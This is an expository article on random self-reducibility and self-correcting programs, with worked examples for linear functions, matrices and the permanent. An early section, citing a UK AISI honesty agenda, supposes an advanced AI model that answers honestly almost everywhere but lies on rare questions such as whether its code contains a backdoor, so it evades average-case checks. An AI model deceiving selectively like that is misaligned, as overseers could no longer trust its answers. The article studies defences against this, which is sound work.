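# Random self-reducibility, self-correcting programs and honesty on each question

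## Why is a solver that is right on most questions not enough?

A function is random self-reducible if its value at any particular input can be computed from its values at a few random inputs. Cryptographers used this property in the early 1980s, and by the end of that decade computer scientists had also used it to correct the answers of faulty programs. If a program computes such a function correctly on most inputs, a short procedure called a self-corrector can run the program on random inputs and combine the answers to get the right value on every input with high probability. This doesn't require examining the program's code.

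A self-corrector is useful when a program, here called a solver, is right on most inputs but not all. Suppose the solver accepts a million different inputs and gets 10,000 of them wrong, so its error rate, written ε, is 1%. Someone who needs the answer for one particular input can't learn from this rate whether that input is among the 10,000. If it is, the solver gets it wrong every time, so asking again doesn't help. Repetition also helps little if the solver answers with some randomness, as a chatbot does. If it gives the wrong answer nine times in ten on that input, a thousand repetitions just make the wrong answer look well supported.

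### Chance in the inputs, chance in the coins

Write f for the function and P for the solver. An average-case guarantee is a bound on the error rate:

Pr over x [ P(x) ≠ f(x) ] ≤ ε

Here the input x is the random thing. It comes from some stated distribution, usually the uniform one, in which every input is equally likely. A worst-case guarantee looks similar and means something quite different:

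for every x: Pr over r [ C(x, r) = f(x) ] ≥ 2/3

C is now a procedure that may consult the solver, and r stands for the procedure's own coin tosses. The input is no longer random. The bound holds for every input, even one picked by an adversary, because the only randomness is in coins that the user tosses in private.

A 2/3 chance of being right on every input is worth having in place of correctness on 99% of inputs, because the user can run the solver again with new coin tosses. A vote over many runs brings the chance of a right answer as close to 1 as the user likes (the arithmetic comes below). Repetition doesn't help in the same way with the 99% guarantee, which only describes the share of inputs the solver handles correctly. An input in the bad set stays there however many times the user runs the solver.

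The difference matters for overseeing AI systems because the guarantees that theorists hope to prove are mostly average-case ones. In 2025, the alignment team at UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, published a research agenda that aims first for honest systems. The team argues that many routes to large-scale harm involve deception, and that people could ask an honest system whether a proposed course of action might cause harm. The team wants "asymptotic guarantees", meaning proofs that a training process with enough resources (good human data, training time, network capacity) yields a system that meets some specification. Even if researchers overcome the current obstacles to such proofs, the team expects learning theory to guarantee only a success rate of 1−ε, with ε small but above zero.

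Standard learning theory treats the remaining failures as scattered at random over the data. UK AISI is concerned about a sufficiently advanced model that controls where they fall. Such a model could answer honestly on 99.99% of questions and lie only on the few that ask whether code it wrote contains a backdoor, and its measured error rate would still be very low. The agenda also sketches a safety argument for debate, a training game in which honest and accurate answers should be the winning strategy. A developer making that argument would have to defend four claims, one of which is that mostly correct answers are good enough for safety. That claim fails where a single dishonest output could do the damage. As a simple remedy, the team suggests averaging over many outputs, so that nobody ever acts on a single response. This helps only if the outputs don't all share the same failure, and a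 self-corrector is in effect a way to ensure that they don't.

The goal is per-question honesty, which means that for every fixed question, the procedure should return the honest answer with high probability over its own coin tosses. An answer is correct if it agrees with the facts, and honest if it agrees with the system's own best estimate of the facts. That estimate can be wrong, so the procedure may return an answer that is honest but incorrect.

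### Arithmetic that wraps around

The classic self-correctors work with numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. Arithmetic modulo m keeps only the remainder after division by m, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. If the modulus is a prime number p, division works too, except by zero, and the numbers 0 to p−1 form a finite field, written F_p. In F_7, for example, 3 ÷ 5 = 2, because 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves remainder 3 after division by 7.

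Wrapping around lets a random number hide a fixed one completely. If r is picked at random from 0 to m−1 and added to x modulo m, each possible sum comes from exactly one r, so the sum is equally likely to be any of the m numbers, whatever x was. Without wrapping around, the sum can reveal roughly what x was. For example, adding a random number below 100 to 5,000 gives a result that is still close to 5,000.

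### The definition

Erata, Paradise and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Randomized Reductions*, give a compact version of the formal definition. A random self-reduction for f has two parts:

- query functions q₁, …, q_k, each of which takes the input x and a random string r and returns another input for f;
- a recovery function p, which takes x, r and the k answers and returns a value.

For any x, each query q_i(x, r) must be uniformly random over all the inputs when r is random. And the recovery must work for every r:

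f(x) = p(x, r, f(q₁(x, r)), …, f(q_k(x, r)))

The uniformity condition applies to each query separately. The queries may be heavily correlated with each other, and they usually have to be, since otherwise they would carry no information about x. Linear functions are the simplest family that needs two queries, which are x + r and r. Each is uniformly random on its own, but anyone who sees both can find x by subtracting.

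An example with a single query can be worked by hand. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1, and then they repeat. Every number x from 1 to 6 is therefore 3 raised to some exponent, and that exponent is f(x), the discrete logarithm of x. Since 6 is the third number in the list, f(6) = 3. For a prime hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a fast way to compute discrete logarithms on an ordinary computer, and a good deal of cryptography depends on that. We can find f(6) by asking the solver about a different number. We pick a random exponent r from 1 to 6, say 4, and multiply 6 by 3⁴. Modulo 7, 3⁴ is 4, and 6 × 4 = 24 leaves 3, so we ask the solver for f(3), which is 1. The multiplication added 4 to the exponent, so we subtract 4 and get 1 − 4 = −3. Exponents here wrap around at 6, so this equals 3, which matches the list.

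Now suppose that the solver is wrong only on input 6. Anyone who asks it for f(6) directly always gets a wrong answer. Anyone who uses the reduction sends the solver a number that is equally likely to be any of the six inputs, and so gets f(6) right with probability 5/6. The same probability applies to the other five inputs, which the solver always gets right when asked directly, so the reduction spreads the error evenly over all six inputs.

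### From mostly right to almost certainly right

When a reduction makes k queries instead of one, each query is still uniform and lands on a faulty input with probability at most ε, so the chance that at least one of them does is at most kε. This bound holds even when the queries are correlated, which is why the definition can allow correlation. *On the Impact of Cryptography on Complexity Theory* (Goldreich, 2019) states the result in its most common form: if a solver is right on at least a 1 − 1/(3k) fraction of inputs, the reduction gives the right answer on each input with probability at least 2/3. A solver with an error rate of 1% can therefore support a reduction with up to 33 queries.

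The argument depends only on the size of the faulty set. Even someone who knows the whole procedure in advance gains nothing by choosing where the solver's errors fall, as long as the coin flips stay private. For functions that have a reduction, this fully answers the worry about strategically placed failures. It assumes a fixed solver, whose reply to a query depends only on that query and not on earlier queries or the purpose of the questioning. It also assumes that the questions have random stand-ins of this kind. These are easy to arrange for numbers modulo 7, but it is much less clear that this is possible for questions in English.

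To raise the probability of a right answer from 2/3 to near certainty, the procedure runs the whole reduction many times with fresh random choices and takes the most common result. Feigenbaum and Fortnow, in *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets*, calculate how many runs are needed when each succeeds with probability 3/4. The expected number of right results in n runs is 3n/4, and the most common result can be wrong only if the actual number is lower by n/4 or more. The Chernoff bound, a standard inequality for sums of independent random variables, shows that this happens with probability at most e^(−n/24). So 24t runs bring the chance of error below 2^(−t), and 480 runs bring it below one in a million. If each run succeeds with probability only 2/3, the same inequality gives e^(−n/48), so twice as many runs are enough.

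The vote works because each run uses new random bits to choose its queries to the solver, which makes the runs independent. If the solver is wrong on the original question, asking it that question 480 times and taking a vote does not help, because it makes the same error each time.

Feigenbaum and Fortnow also loosen the definition. Their queries don't have to be uniform, as long as the distribution of each query depends only on the length of x. Recovery may fail for up to a quarter of the random strings, and in the "adaptive" version a later query may depend on the answers to earlier ones. If the queries aren't uniform, the solver has to be mostly right under the distribution they do follow, so a low error rate on the inputs that people normally send is no help if the reduction sends different ones.

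### Where the idea came from

This work began with a search for problems that are hard on average, which is nearly the opposite of wanting programs that are right everywhere. In 1984 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali published an encryption scheme that hides a single bit in a random number modulo N, where N is the product of two primes. The bit decides whether the number is a square modulo N, and an eavesdropper who can't tell squares from non-squares learns nothing. Because the scheme sends random numbers, it isn't secure just because *some* numbers are hard to classify. Goldreich recalls that Shimon Even had recognized in the late 1970s that a proof that breaking a code is hard in the worst case doesn't make the code secure. Goldwasser and Micali solved this problem with a random self-reduction. Multiplying a number by a random square disguises it without changing whether it is a square.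 So anyone who could classify random numbers modulo N could classify every number modulo N, and if the problem is hard for any numbers modulo N, it is hard on average.

Designers of discrete logarithm algorithms had already used the same kind of randomisation as a computational trick, but Goldreich credits Goldwasser and Micali with first using it to establish hardness. Cryptographers use the theorem to show that if some instances are hard, random instances are hard too. Self-correction applies the contrapositive to faulty programs. If a program succeeds on random inputs, it can be used to solve the problem on every input.

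Formal study began in the late 1980s, when Martín Abadi, Joan Feigenbaum and Joe Kilian asked how a weak computer could get help from a powerful one without showing it the data. Their reductions sent a single random query. Ronald Rivest asked what would happen with several powerful helpers that can't communicate with each other. Around 1990, Donald Beaver and Feigenbaum showed that n + 1 such helpers are enough for any function on n-bit inputs, and that none of them learns anything about the input beyond its length. However, the helpers have to evaluate a polynomial built from the function, which may be far harder than evaluating the function itself. Richard Lipton then used the same construction to test programs. Feigenbaum and Fortnow credit him with first stating it in terms of polynomials and with noting that it covers the permanent, a quantity defined on a square table of numbers and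 notoriously hard to compute.

Meanwhile, Manuel Blum and his colleagues in Berkeley approached the problem from software. Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, introduced the program checker, which examines a program's answer on one input and either confirms it or reports that the program is faulty. Many of the early checkers did this by comparing the answer with the program's answers on correlated random inputs. A year later, Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1990), in *Self-Testing/Correcting with Applications to Numerical Problems*, went from catching errors to repairing them. The lecture notes *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions* explain the motive, which is that users have little reason to trust complicated, highly optimised code. The notes pair the self-corrector with a self-tester, which gives the user evidence that the program is correct on most inputs.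 The corrector needs this tester because it guarantees nothing if the solver makes too many errors. A user could measure those errors against a trusted way of computing the function, but a user who already had one would have much less need of the solver.

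## How can a program that often errs on linear functions be tested and corrected?

Blum and colleagues call a function f linear if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for every pair of inputs x and y. Multiplying by a fixed number modulo m is an example. Another is the parity of chosen bits in an n-bit string (whether the number of 1s among them is odd), if we add strings bit by bit modulo 2. The function f(x) = 17x + 5 isn't linear in this sense, because f(x) + f(y) contains the 5 twice and f(x + y) contains it once. The inputs must form a group, which is a set in which one can add and subtract without leaving the set, and so must the outputs. Mathematicians call such a function a homomorphism.

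Correcting a faulty solver for a linear function is easy, but it is harder to test whether the solver is accurate enough to correct. Most of the mathematics below concerns that test.

### Two calls and a subtraction

Let P be a solver for a linear function f, with error rate ε. To compute f(x), the corrector draws r at random from all the inputs, calls P on x + r and on r, and outputs

P(x + r) − P(r)

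It repeats this with a new r each time and returns the most common output.

One trial fails with probability at most 2ε. The inputs r and x + r are each uniformly random, so each call is wrong with probability ε, and at least one is wrong with probability at most 2ε. If both are right, the output is f(x + r) − f(r), which equals f(x) because f is linear.

If a solver P errs on one input in eight, each trial fails with probability at most 1/4. For a final error of 1%, the Chernoff bound e^(−n/24) gives 111 trials. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003), which summarizes the work of Blum and colleagues, gives 12 ln(1/β) trials for a final error of β, or 56 trials here. Both figures are higher than necessary. Adding up the binomial probabilities directly shows that 19 trials, or 38 calls to P, are enough, since the chance that ten or more of them fail is 0.89%. With 17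 trials, the chance that a majority fail is still 1.24%. Even this calculation is pessimistic, because it assumes that all the failed trials produce the same wrong number.

The argument needs each trial to succeed more than half the time, so it covers error rates below 1/4. (Other correctors can tolerate more errors, for reasons that come later.)

Suppose f(x) = 17x modulo 101, and P is right everywhere except at 6, the input the user cares about. The right answer is 1, because 17 × 6 = 102, but P returns 50. If the corrector draws r = 40, it calls P on 46 and 40, gets 75 and 74, and outputs their difference, 1. It can go wrong only if one of its calls is on 6, which happens when r = 0 or r = 6. The first gives 50 − 0 = 50, and the second gives P(12) − P(6) = 2 − 50, or 53 modulo 101. The other 99 values of r all give 1, so a single trial is right about 98% of the time, even though calling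 P directly on 6 always gives the wrong answer. The failure probability is 2/101, which is exactly 2ε, so the 2ε bound can't be improved in general.

The corrector never uses the number 17. In this toy case a user could run the corrector to find f(1) and then multiply by hand, but that shortcut doesn't scale. A parity function on n-bit strings has n separate coefficients, and as *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions* points out, learning the whole function takes many more calls than correcting one value. The 38 calls are enough to correct one value for strings of any length.

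### Checking without known answers

The corrector's guarantee depends on ε, which the user doesn't know. Blum and colleagues' test for linearity picks x and y at random and checks whether

P(x) + P(y) = P(x + y)

The check takes three calls to P and requires no known value of f. By repeating it, the user can estimate δ, the fraction of pairs (x, y) that fail. The user wants to use δ to infer d, the fraction of inputs on which P differs from the nearest linear function, whichever that is.

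Conversely, δ ≤ 3d, because the points x, y and x + y are each uniformly random and a check can fail only if P differs from the nearest linear function on at least one of them. *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) derives this bound and the corrector's 2ε bound within a formal logical theory, up to small error terms.

The failure rate also has a simple lower bound. The check must fail if P differs from the nearest linear function at exactly one of the three points. Any two of the points are independent, so this happens with probability at least 3d − 6d². For small d, the two bounds are nearly equal, and the failure rate is about 3d. But 3d − 6d² peaks at d = 1/4 and falls to zero at d = 1/2. Going by this bound alone, a solver that fails few checks could be very close to a linear function or far from every linear function.

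### The proof over bits

Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues proved in *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two* that δ ≥ d for functions that turn n-bit strings into single bits, where δ is the fraction of checks a function fails and d is the fraction of inputs on which it differs from the nearest parity function. A solver that fails 5% of the checks therefore agrees with some parity function on at least 95% of inputs. The proof uses Fourier analysis, and Raskhodnikova (2020) sets it out in short steps in *Sublinear Algorithms*.

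Write the bit 0 as +1 and the bit 1 as −1. Adding bits modulo 2 then becomes multiplying signs, and P passes a check when P(x) · P(y) · P(x + y) = 1. There are 2ⁿ linear functions, one for each set S of bit positions; call the parity of those positions χ_S. Let c_S be the average of P(x) · χ_S(x) over all strings x. The product is +1 where the two functions agree and −1 where they don't, so

c_S = 1 − 2 · (fraction of strings on which P and χ_S disagree)

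The largest of these numbers belongs to the nearest linear function and equals 1 − 2d.

Two different parity functions agree on exactly half the strings, so the average of their product is 0. In geometric terms they are perpendicular, and there are enough of them to serve as coordinate axes, so P is the sum of all the c_S · χ_S. By Pythagoras' theorem (called Parseval's identity in this setting), the squares of the coordinates c_S add up to 1.

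Now substitute that sum for P in P(x) · P(y) · P(x + y) and average over all x and y. Every term that mixes different parity functions averages to 0, and what remains is the sum of the cubes c_S³. The same average is also 1 − 2δ, because the product is +1 on a pass and −1 on a failure. Therefore

1 − 2δ = Σ c_S³ ≤ (largest c_S) · Σ c_S² = 1 − 2d

and so δ ≥ d.

We can check this on the AND of two bits, which is 1 only on the string 11. Its four coordinates are ½, ½, ½ and −½. Their squares add up to 1 and their cubes to ¼, so 1 − 2δ = ¼ and δ = 3/8. Counting gives the same number, since 6 of the 16 pairs fail. No linear function is nearer to AND than the zero function, which differs from it on one string in four, so d = 1/4 and δ is indeed larger.

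With this theorem, a user can rule out a distance of 1/8 or more with 99% confidence if 35 checks all pass, because (7/8)³⁵ is just under 1%. The number of checks doesn't depend on n. But requiring every check to pass is too strict in practice. A solver with an error rate of 1%, which the corrector could easily handle, fails about 3% of the checks, so it would fail at least one of the 35 about two-thirds of the time. A practical tester therefore counts failures and compares the total with a threshold.

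Bellare and colleagues also showed that the easy bound 3d − 6d² is the exact minimum failure rate for distances d up to 5/16, and that any solver at distance 1/4 or more fails at least 45/128 of the checks, about 35%. *Breaking the e-soundness bound of the linearity test over gf(2)* later improved on their lower bounds.

### Other groups and the constant 2/9

The Fourier argument relies on answers being single bits. The original argument of Blum and colleagues is more general and uses the corrector. Let g(x) be the most common value of P(x + y) − P(y) over all y, which is what the corrector would return for x after a very large number of trials. If δ is below 2/9, then g is linear, and for every x, P(x + y) − P(y) equals g(x) for more than two-thirds of the choices of y.

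P is therefore close to g. Wherever P(x) ≠ g(x), more than two-thirds of the choices of y give P(x + y) − P(y) ≠ P(x), and each of those is a failed check. Thus δ is at least 2/3 of the distance between P and g, so d is at most 1.5δ.

Proving that g is linear takes more work, but *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions* gives an easier version of the proof for failure rates below 1/16. Suppose the corrector's trials agree almost unanimously on x and also on y. For a random z, a trial for x that uses y + z as its random number gives P(x + y + z) − P(y + z), which is almost always g(x). A trial for y that uses z gives P(y + z) − P(z), which is almost always g(y). When we add the two, P(y + z) cancels and leaves P(x + y + z) − P(z), which is a trial for x + y that uses z. Most trials for x + y therefore give g(x) + g(y), so g(x + y) equals that sum. This argument covers only inputs whose trials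 almost all agree. Most inputs are like that, so any other input is the sum of two of them, and the same cancellation shows that its trials mostly agree as well.

The bound d ≤ 1.5δ is loose when δ is small, but combining it with the easy lower bound δ ≥ 3d − 6d² gives a tighter one. If 5% of checks fail, the first bound gives d ≤ 7.5%. The second allows only distances up to about 1.7% or above 48%, so d is at most about 1.7%.

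Accounts differ on who first proved the result for groups where the order of addition matters. Bellare and colleagues credit Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld with proving it for arbitrary finite groups, while *Derandomized Non-Abelian Homomorphism Testing in Low Soundness Regime* (2024) credits a 2007 paper by Ben-Or, Coppersmith, Luby and Rubinfeld.

### Coppersmith's example

The constant 2/9 isn't a weakness of the proof. Don Coppersmith found a function that fails exactly 2/9 of the checks and is far from every linear function. It works modulo any larger multiple of 3, and modulo 9 we can write it out in full. P rounds its input to the nearest multiple of 3, and 8 rounds up to 9, which is 0:

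| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(x) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Rounding changes each input by −1, 0 or 1. If the changes to x and y add up to −1, 0 or 1, that total is also the change to x + y, and the check passes. For example, P(1) + P(2) = 0 + 3 = 3, and P(3) = 3. The check fails only if both inputs are one above a multiple of 3, or both are one below. For instance, P(1) + P(1) = 0, but P(2) = 3. Each case covers a third of the choices for x and a third of the choices for y, or 1/9 of all pairs, so P passes 7/9 of the checks.

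The linear functions modulo 9 are the nine functions cx, with c from 0 to 8. Six of them agree with P on three inputs, and the other three agree with it only at 0. So even the nearest linear function differs from P on two-thirds of inputs.

Running the corrector on this P shows why the theorem stops at 2/9. For x = 2, a trial gives 3 for two-thirds of the values of r and 0 for the rest, so the vote returns 3, which is P's own answer. The same happens at every input, so the corrector reproduces P exactly, and P isn't linear. Voting removes errors scattered around a linear function, but P's answers are consistent with each other in a way that is close enough to linearity for the vote to leave them unchanged.

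The example also shows that a lower failure rate doesn't always mean a smaller distance. A solver at distance 1/4 from the nearest linear function fails at least 3/8 of the checks, while Coppersmith's function, at distance 2/3, fails only 2/9. Over bits, a function far from linear can't have such a low failure rate, because the failure rate is never below the distance. *A General Framework for Low Soundness Homomorphism Testing* (2025) confirms that passing more than 7/9 of the checks implies closeness to a homomorphism for any finite groups, and that the test becomes very unreliable at low pass rates, even for arithmetic modulo m. A user who wants to correct a solver should therefore reject it even at failure rates well below 2/9.

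### The nearest linear function may be the wrong one

The test so far does not use the intended function. A solver that computes 18x modulo 101 when it should compute 17x passes every check, because 18x is also linear. The corrector then always returns 18x, which is wrong at every input except 0. A solver that always returns 0 also passes. Both procedures lead to the linear function nearest to P, and more checks or trials only make the user more certain of reaching that function, which may not be the intended one.

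The remedy is to add a known value. Suppose the user knows that f(1) = 17. Checking whether P(1) = 17 isn't enough, since a solver could be right at 1 and compute 18x everywhere else. A better check picks z at random and asks whether

P(z + 1) − P(z) = 17

This test, which Warmbrand calls the neighbour test, is one trial of the corrector at the input 1. If P is close to a linear function L, the left side equals L(1) for nearly every z, so if L is the wrong function, P fails nearly every time. A linear function modulo 101 is determined by its value at 1, so one known value is enough to identify f. A parity function on n bits needs n known values, one for each string that contains a single 1.

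The tester for modular multiplication combines the two checks. It treats x · y modulo R as a linear function of x, with y fixed during each check, and uses the fact that raising x by 1 raises the product by y. For a 1% chance of a wrong verdict, Warmbrand's formulas give 6,903 linearity checks, of which at most 1 in 144 may fail, and 192 neighbour checks, of which up to a quarter may fail. The neighbour checks can be fewer and more lenient because the cases they separate are far apart. With 99% probability, the tester passes any solver whose error rate is at most 1/864 and fails any solver whose error rate is 1/16 or more, but it guarantees neither result for error rates in between. The 1/864 limit leaves a margin, since a solver with that error rate fails at most 3/864 of the linearity checks, which is half the threshold.

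Multiplication of ordinary integers doesn't need the neighbour test. Here x is a number below 2ⁿ, and the tester adds two such numbers x₁ and x₂ modulo 2ⁿ to get x. If the sum overflows, the true products satisfy

x₁ · y + x₂ · y = x · y + 2ⁿ · y

and the tester includes the last term in its check. That term already contains information about the right answer, because it depends on y. If P passes, the difference between P and true multiplication is close to a linear function from the numbers modulo 2ⁿ to the integers. The only such function is zero: adding any input to itself 2ⁿ times gives 0, so its value times 2ⁿ must be 0 too. So P must be close to true multiplication.

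### Matrix products and other problems

To correct a multiplication program, the corrector has to split both inputs, x and y. If it randomised only x, a program that fails whenever its second input is y would fail on every call, even if its error rate over all pairs were tiny.

The same reduction works for matrices. Let A and B be square matrices with entries in a finite field. The corrector draws two random matrices R and S of the same size and uses the identity

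AB = RS + R(B − S) + (A − R)S + (A − R)(B − S)

It sends these four products to the solver and adds up the answers. R, A − R, S and B − S are each uniformly random, and R and S are independent, so each call gets a uniformly random pair of matrices. If the solver's error rate is at most 1/16, all four answers are right with probability at least 3/4. The vote works as it does for linear functions with ε = 1/8, except that 19 trials take 76 calls instead of 38.

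Suppose the matrices are 2 × 2 with entries modulo 7, and the solver is wrong whenever its first matrix is the identity. There are 7⁴ = 2,401 possible first matrices, so the error rate is 1/2,401, but the solver always gets the product of the identity and B wrong. To compute that product, the corrector gives the solver R and A − R as first matrices, where A is the identity. One of them is the identity only if R is the identity or zero, so a trial goes wrong with probability at most 2/2,401.

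Apart from calling the program P, the corrector only draws random numbers, adds and subtracts. Adding two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes a million steps, while multiplying them by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications. Blum and colleagues required a tester or corrector to do less work of its own than any correct program for the function, so that it can't simply be another program for the same function. Warmbrand notes that if a user checked P against a second full program, the same coding mistake could easily appear in both. Blum and colleagues also required the total running time, including all calls to P, to stay within a constant factor of P's own. A tester and corrector that meet these conditions work for any program meant to compute the function, including faster ones written later.

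Their paper covers remainders, modular and integer multiplication, integer division, modular exponentiation, products of polynomials, and the product, inverse and determinant of matrices. Correcting the inverse takes only one call per trial. If A has an inverse and R is a uniformly random matrix, then AR is also uniformly random. If R has an inverse too, R times the inverse of AR equals the inverse of A. With entries modulo 101, about 99% of matrices have an inverse, and the corrector can draw another R if the first doesn't. A multiplication program, corrected as above, can compute AR.

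The determinant can be corrected much like a linear function because it satisfies det(AR) = det(A) · det(R), the defining equation of a homomorphism with multiplication in place of addition. Each trial therefore outputs P(AR) / P(R) instead of a difference. This works only if A has an inverse. Otherwise AR never has one either, so the query is no longer uniformly random, and a program that fails on exactly the matrices without inverses would defeat the corrector. The determinant is also a polynomial in the entries of the matrix, and a corrector built for polynomials works whether or not A has an inverse.

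## How does the same idea recover the permanent of any matrix?

The determinant of an n × n matrix is a sum of products. Each product takes one entry from every row, with no two in the same column, and half of the products have a minus sign. The permanent is the same sum with every sign positive. For the matrix A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the determinant is 1·4 − 2·3 = −2, and the permanent, written perm(A), is 1·4 + 2·3 = 10.

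The corrector for determinants used the rule det(AR) = det(A) · det(R), which permanents don't obey. If R has rows (5, 1) and (2, 3), then perm(A) · perm(R) = 10 · 17 = 170, but perm(AR) = 296. A corrector for permanents has to use a different property, that the permanent is a low-degree polynomial.

### Why the permanent is hard to compute

Both sums have n! products, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for n = 20, but Gaussian elimination finds the determinant in about n³ steps. It adds multiples of one row to another, which leaves the determinant unchanged, until every entry below the diagonal is zero and only one product remains. In A, subtracting three times the first row from the second gives the rows (1, 2) and (0, −2). The determinant is still −2, but the permanent changes from 10 to −2.

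Valiant (1979) explains in *The Complexity of Computing the Permanent* why Gaussian elimination fails for permanents in general. Adding one row of a matrix to another changes its determinant or permanent by that of a matrix with two equal rows. The determinant of such a matrix is zero, but its permanent is only guaranteed to be even, if the entries are integers. Elimination therefore works modulo 2, where permanents equal determinants anyway. The best exact formulas that Lipton and Regan (2011) cite in *Valiant’s Permanent Contributions* take about n · 2ⁿ steps.

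Suppose n workers have to fill n jobs, and the entry in row i and column j of a matrix is 1 if worker i can do job j and 0 otherwise. A product in the permanent's sum equals 1 exactly when it corresponds to an assignment that gives every worker a different job they can do, so the permanent is the number of such assignments. Fast algorithms, meaning those whose number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, can find one assignment or show that none exists. Counting all of them seems to be much harder.

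To explain this, Valiant defined #P (read "sharp P"), the class of problems in which the task is to count solutions and a computer can check any proposed solution quickly. One example is counting the true-or-false settings that satisfy a logical formula. Valiant proved that computing the permanent of 0/1 matrices is #P-complete, which means that it is in #P and that a fast program for it would give a fast program for every other problem in #P. His proof turns a formula into a matrix whose permanent is the number of satisfying settings times a known power of 4. Each satisfying setting contributes that power of 4 to the sum, and all other contributions cancel. The matrix entries range from −1 to 3, so a second step takes the matrix modulo several primes and turns each result into a larger matrix of 0s and 1s. The permanent of each 0/1 matrix has the same remainder as the original permanent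 when divided by the corresponding prime, and together the remainders determine the original permanent.

Nobody has proved that a fast program for permanents is impossible. But we could use such a program to decide whether a formula has a satisfying setting, so P would equal NP, which few computer scientists expect.

### A random line through the matrix

Each product in the permanent multiplies n entries, so the permanent is a polynomial of degree n in the n² entries of the matrix. Lipton's reduction uses nothing else about it. The reduction works modulo a prime p larger than n + 1. To find perm(A) with a solver P, the corrector does the following:

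1. It draws a random matrix R, with each entry equally likely to be any number from 0 to p − 1.
2. It asks P for the permanents of A + R, A + 2R, and so on up to A + (n + 1)R.
3. It finds the polynomial g of degree at most n whose values at 1, 2, …, n + 1 are P's answers.
4. It outputs g(0).

This works because, for fixed A and R, the permanent of A + tR is a polynomial in t of degree at most n. Each entry of A + tR has the form a + tr, and the permanent is a sum of products of n such entries. At t = 0, the polynomial equals perm(A). The matrices A + tR form a line through A, and if all the answers are right, the corrector can use the values at other points on the line to work out the value at A.

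Redlich and Saraf (2007) note in *Lecture 16* that a polynomial in many variables can have too many coefficients to write down. A general polynomial of degree 10 in the 100 entries of a 10 × 10 matrix has about 47 trillion coefficients, but it has only 11 when restricted to a line.

There is only one possible g in step 3. If two different polynomials of degree at most n agreed at n + 1 points, their difference would be zero at all of those points, and a nonzero polynomial of degree at most n has at most n zeros. The corrector doesn't need the coefficients of g either, because g(0) is a fixed weighted sum of the answers:

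g(0) = Σ (−1)^(t+1) · C(n+1, t) · g(t), for t from 1 to n + 1

Here C(n+1, t) is the number of ways to choose t things out of n + 1. For n = 1 the formula is 2g(1) − g(2), which extends a straight line back by one step. For n = 2 the weights are 3, −3 and 1.

Each query A + tR is uniformly random, whatever A is, because for any t from 1 to n + 1 and any matrix B, exactly one R gives A + tR = B, namely (B − A)/t. The modulus is prime so that we can divide by t. Modulo 12, for example, every entry of 2R is even, so A + 2R would show which entries of A are odd. The prime has to be larger than n + 1 so that there are n + 1 different nonzero values of t. For smaller primes, Redlich and Saraf suggest working in a larger field that contains F_p, but then the solver has to be right on most matrices over that field.

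If P has error rate ε, the probability that any of the n + 1 answers is wrong is at most (n + 1)ε, by the earlier bound for k queries. If all the answers are right, g(0) is exactly perm(A). With an error rate of 1/(3(n + 1)), a run therefore succeeds with probability at least 2/3, as Zhao (2007) proves in *Complexity of Computation Lecture 16*. The corrector then takes a vote over many runs.

A solver with an error rate of 1% meets this condition for matrices up to 32 × 32. At that size each run takes 33 calls, and by the Chernoff bound 222 runs, or 7,326 calls, give a final error below 1%. The corrector also does about 34,000 additions and multiplications per run to prepare the queries. Computing the permanent directly with an n · 2ⁿ formula would take about 137 billion steps, so a user who couldn't do that could still correct the solver.

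### The reduction by hand

We can now compute perm(A) modulo 11 for the same A and R as before. The corrector needs three queries:

| t | Rows of A + tR modulo 11 | Permanent modulo 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, 3), (5, 7) | 42 + 15 = 57, which is 2 |
| 2 | (0, 4), (7, 10) | 0 + 28 = 28, which is 6 |
| 3 | (5, 5), (9, 2) | 10 + 45 = 55, which is 0 |

With the weights 3, −3 and 1, g(0) = 3·2 − 3·6 + 0 = −12, which is 10 modulo 11. This is the permanent of A modulo 11, computed without the corrector ever having queried A. As a check, expanding the permanent of A + tR gives 10 + 8t + 6t² modulo 11, which equals 2, 6 and 0 at the three points and 10 at t = 0.

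Suppose the solver answers 7 instead of 6 to the second query. The result becomes 3·2 − 3·7 + 0 = −15, or 7 modulo 11. Nothing in the three answers shows that one is wrong, because some polynomial of degree at most 2 fits any three values. A single wrong answer always makes the result wrong, since none of the weights is zero modulo p, though two errors can cancel by chance.

There are 11⁴ = 14,641 matrices of this size. If the solver is wrong only on A, the corrector fails only when R is the zero matrix, which has probability 1/14,641. If the solver is wrong only on some other matrix B, three choices of R send one query to B, so the run fails with probability 3/14,641. Since ε is 1/14,641 here, this equals 3ε, and the bound (n + 1)ε can't be improved for this procedure. Other procedures make extra queries and tolerate far more errors.

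### Other polynomials and ordinary integers

The argument works for any polynomial f of degree d, including the determinant, over a field with at least d + 2 elements. To find f(x), the corrector draws a random r, asks for f(x + r), f(x + 2r), …, f(x + (d + 1)r), and interpolates in the same way. It fails with probability at most (d + 1)ε. More variables make each query longer but don't change the number of queries or the error rate the corrector can tolerate.

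Beaver and Feigenbaum's scheme for hiding inputs uses the same construction. It covers every function of n bits because, as Feigenbaum and Fortnow explain, each such function agrees with a polynomial of degree at most n on all 0/1 inputs. The exclusive-or of two bits, for example, is x + y − 2xy. The queries, however, are random field elements rather than bits. Modulo 11, the corrector might query the polynomial at (5, 4), where its value is 2, but a program that computes exclusive-or only for bits can't handle that input. So the corrector can repair a program for the polynomial, but not one for the original function. Evaluating the polynomial can also be slow, since its general formula has 2ⁿ terms.

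To find the permanent of a matrix over the ordinary integers, where numbers don't wrap around, the corrector computes it modulo several primes and combines the remainders. By the Chinese remainder theorem, the remainders modulo different primes determine a number modulo the product of those primes. If no entry is larger than μ in absolute value, the permanent lies between −μⁿ · n! and μⁿ · n!, so Valiant requires a product above 2μⁿ · n!. For A, that limit is 2 · 16 · 2 = 64, so the primes 7 and 11, whose product is 77, are enough. The permanent of A is 3 modulo 7 and 10 modulo 11, and the only number from −38 to 38 with both remainders is 10.

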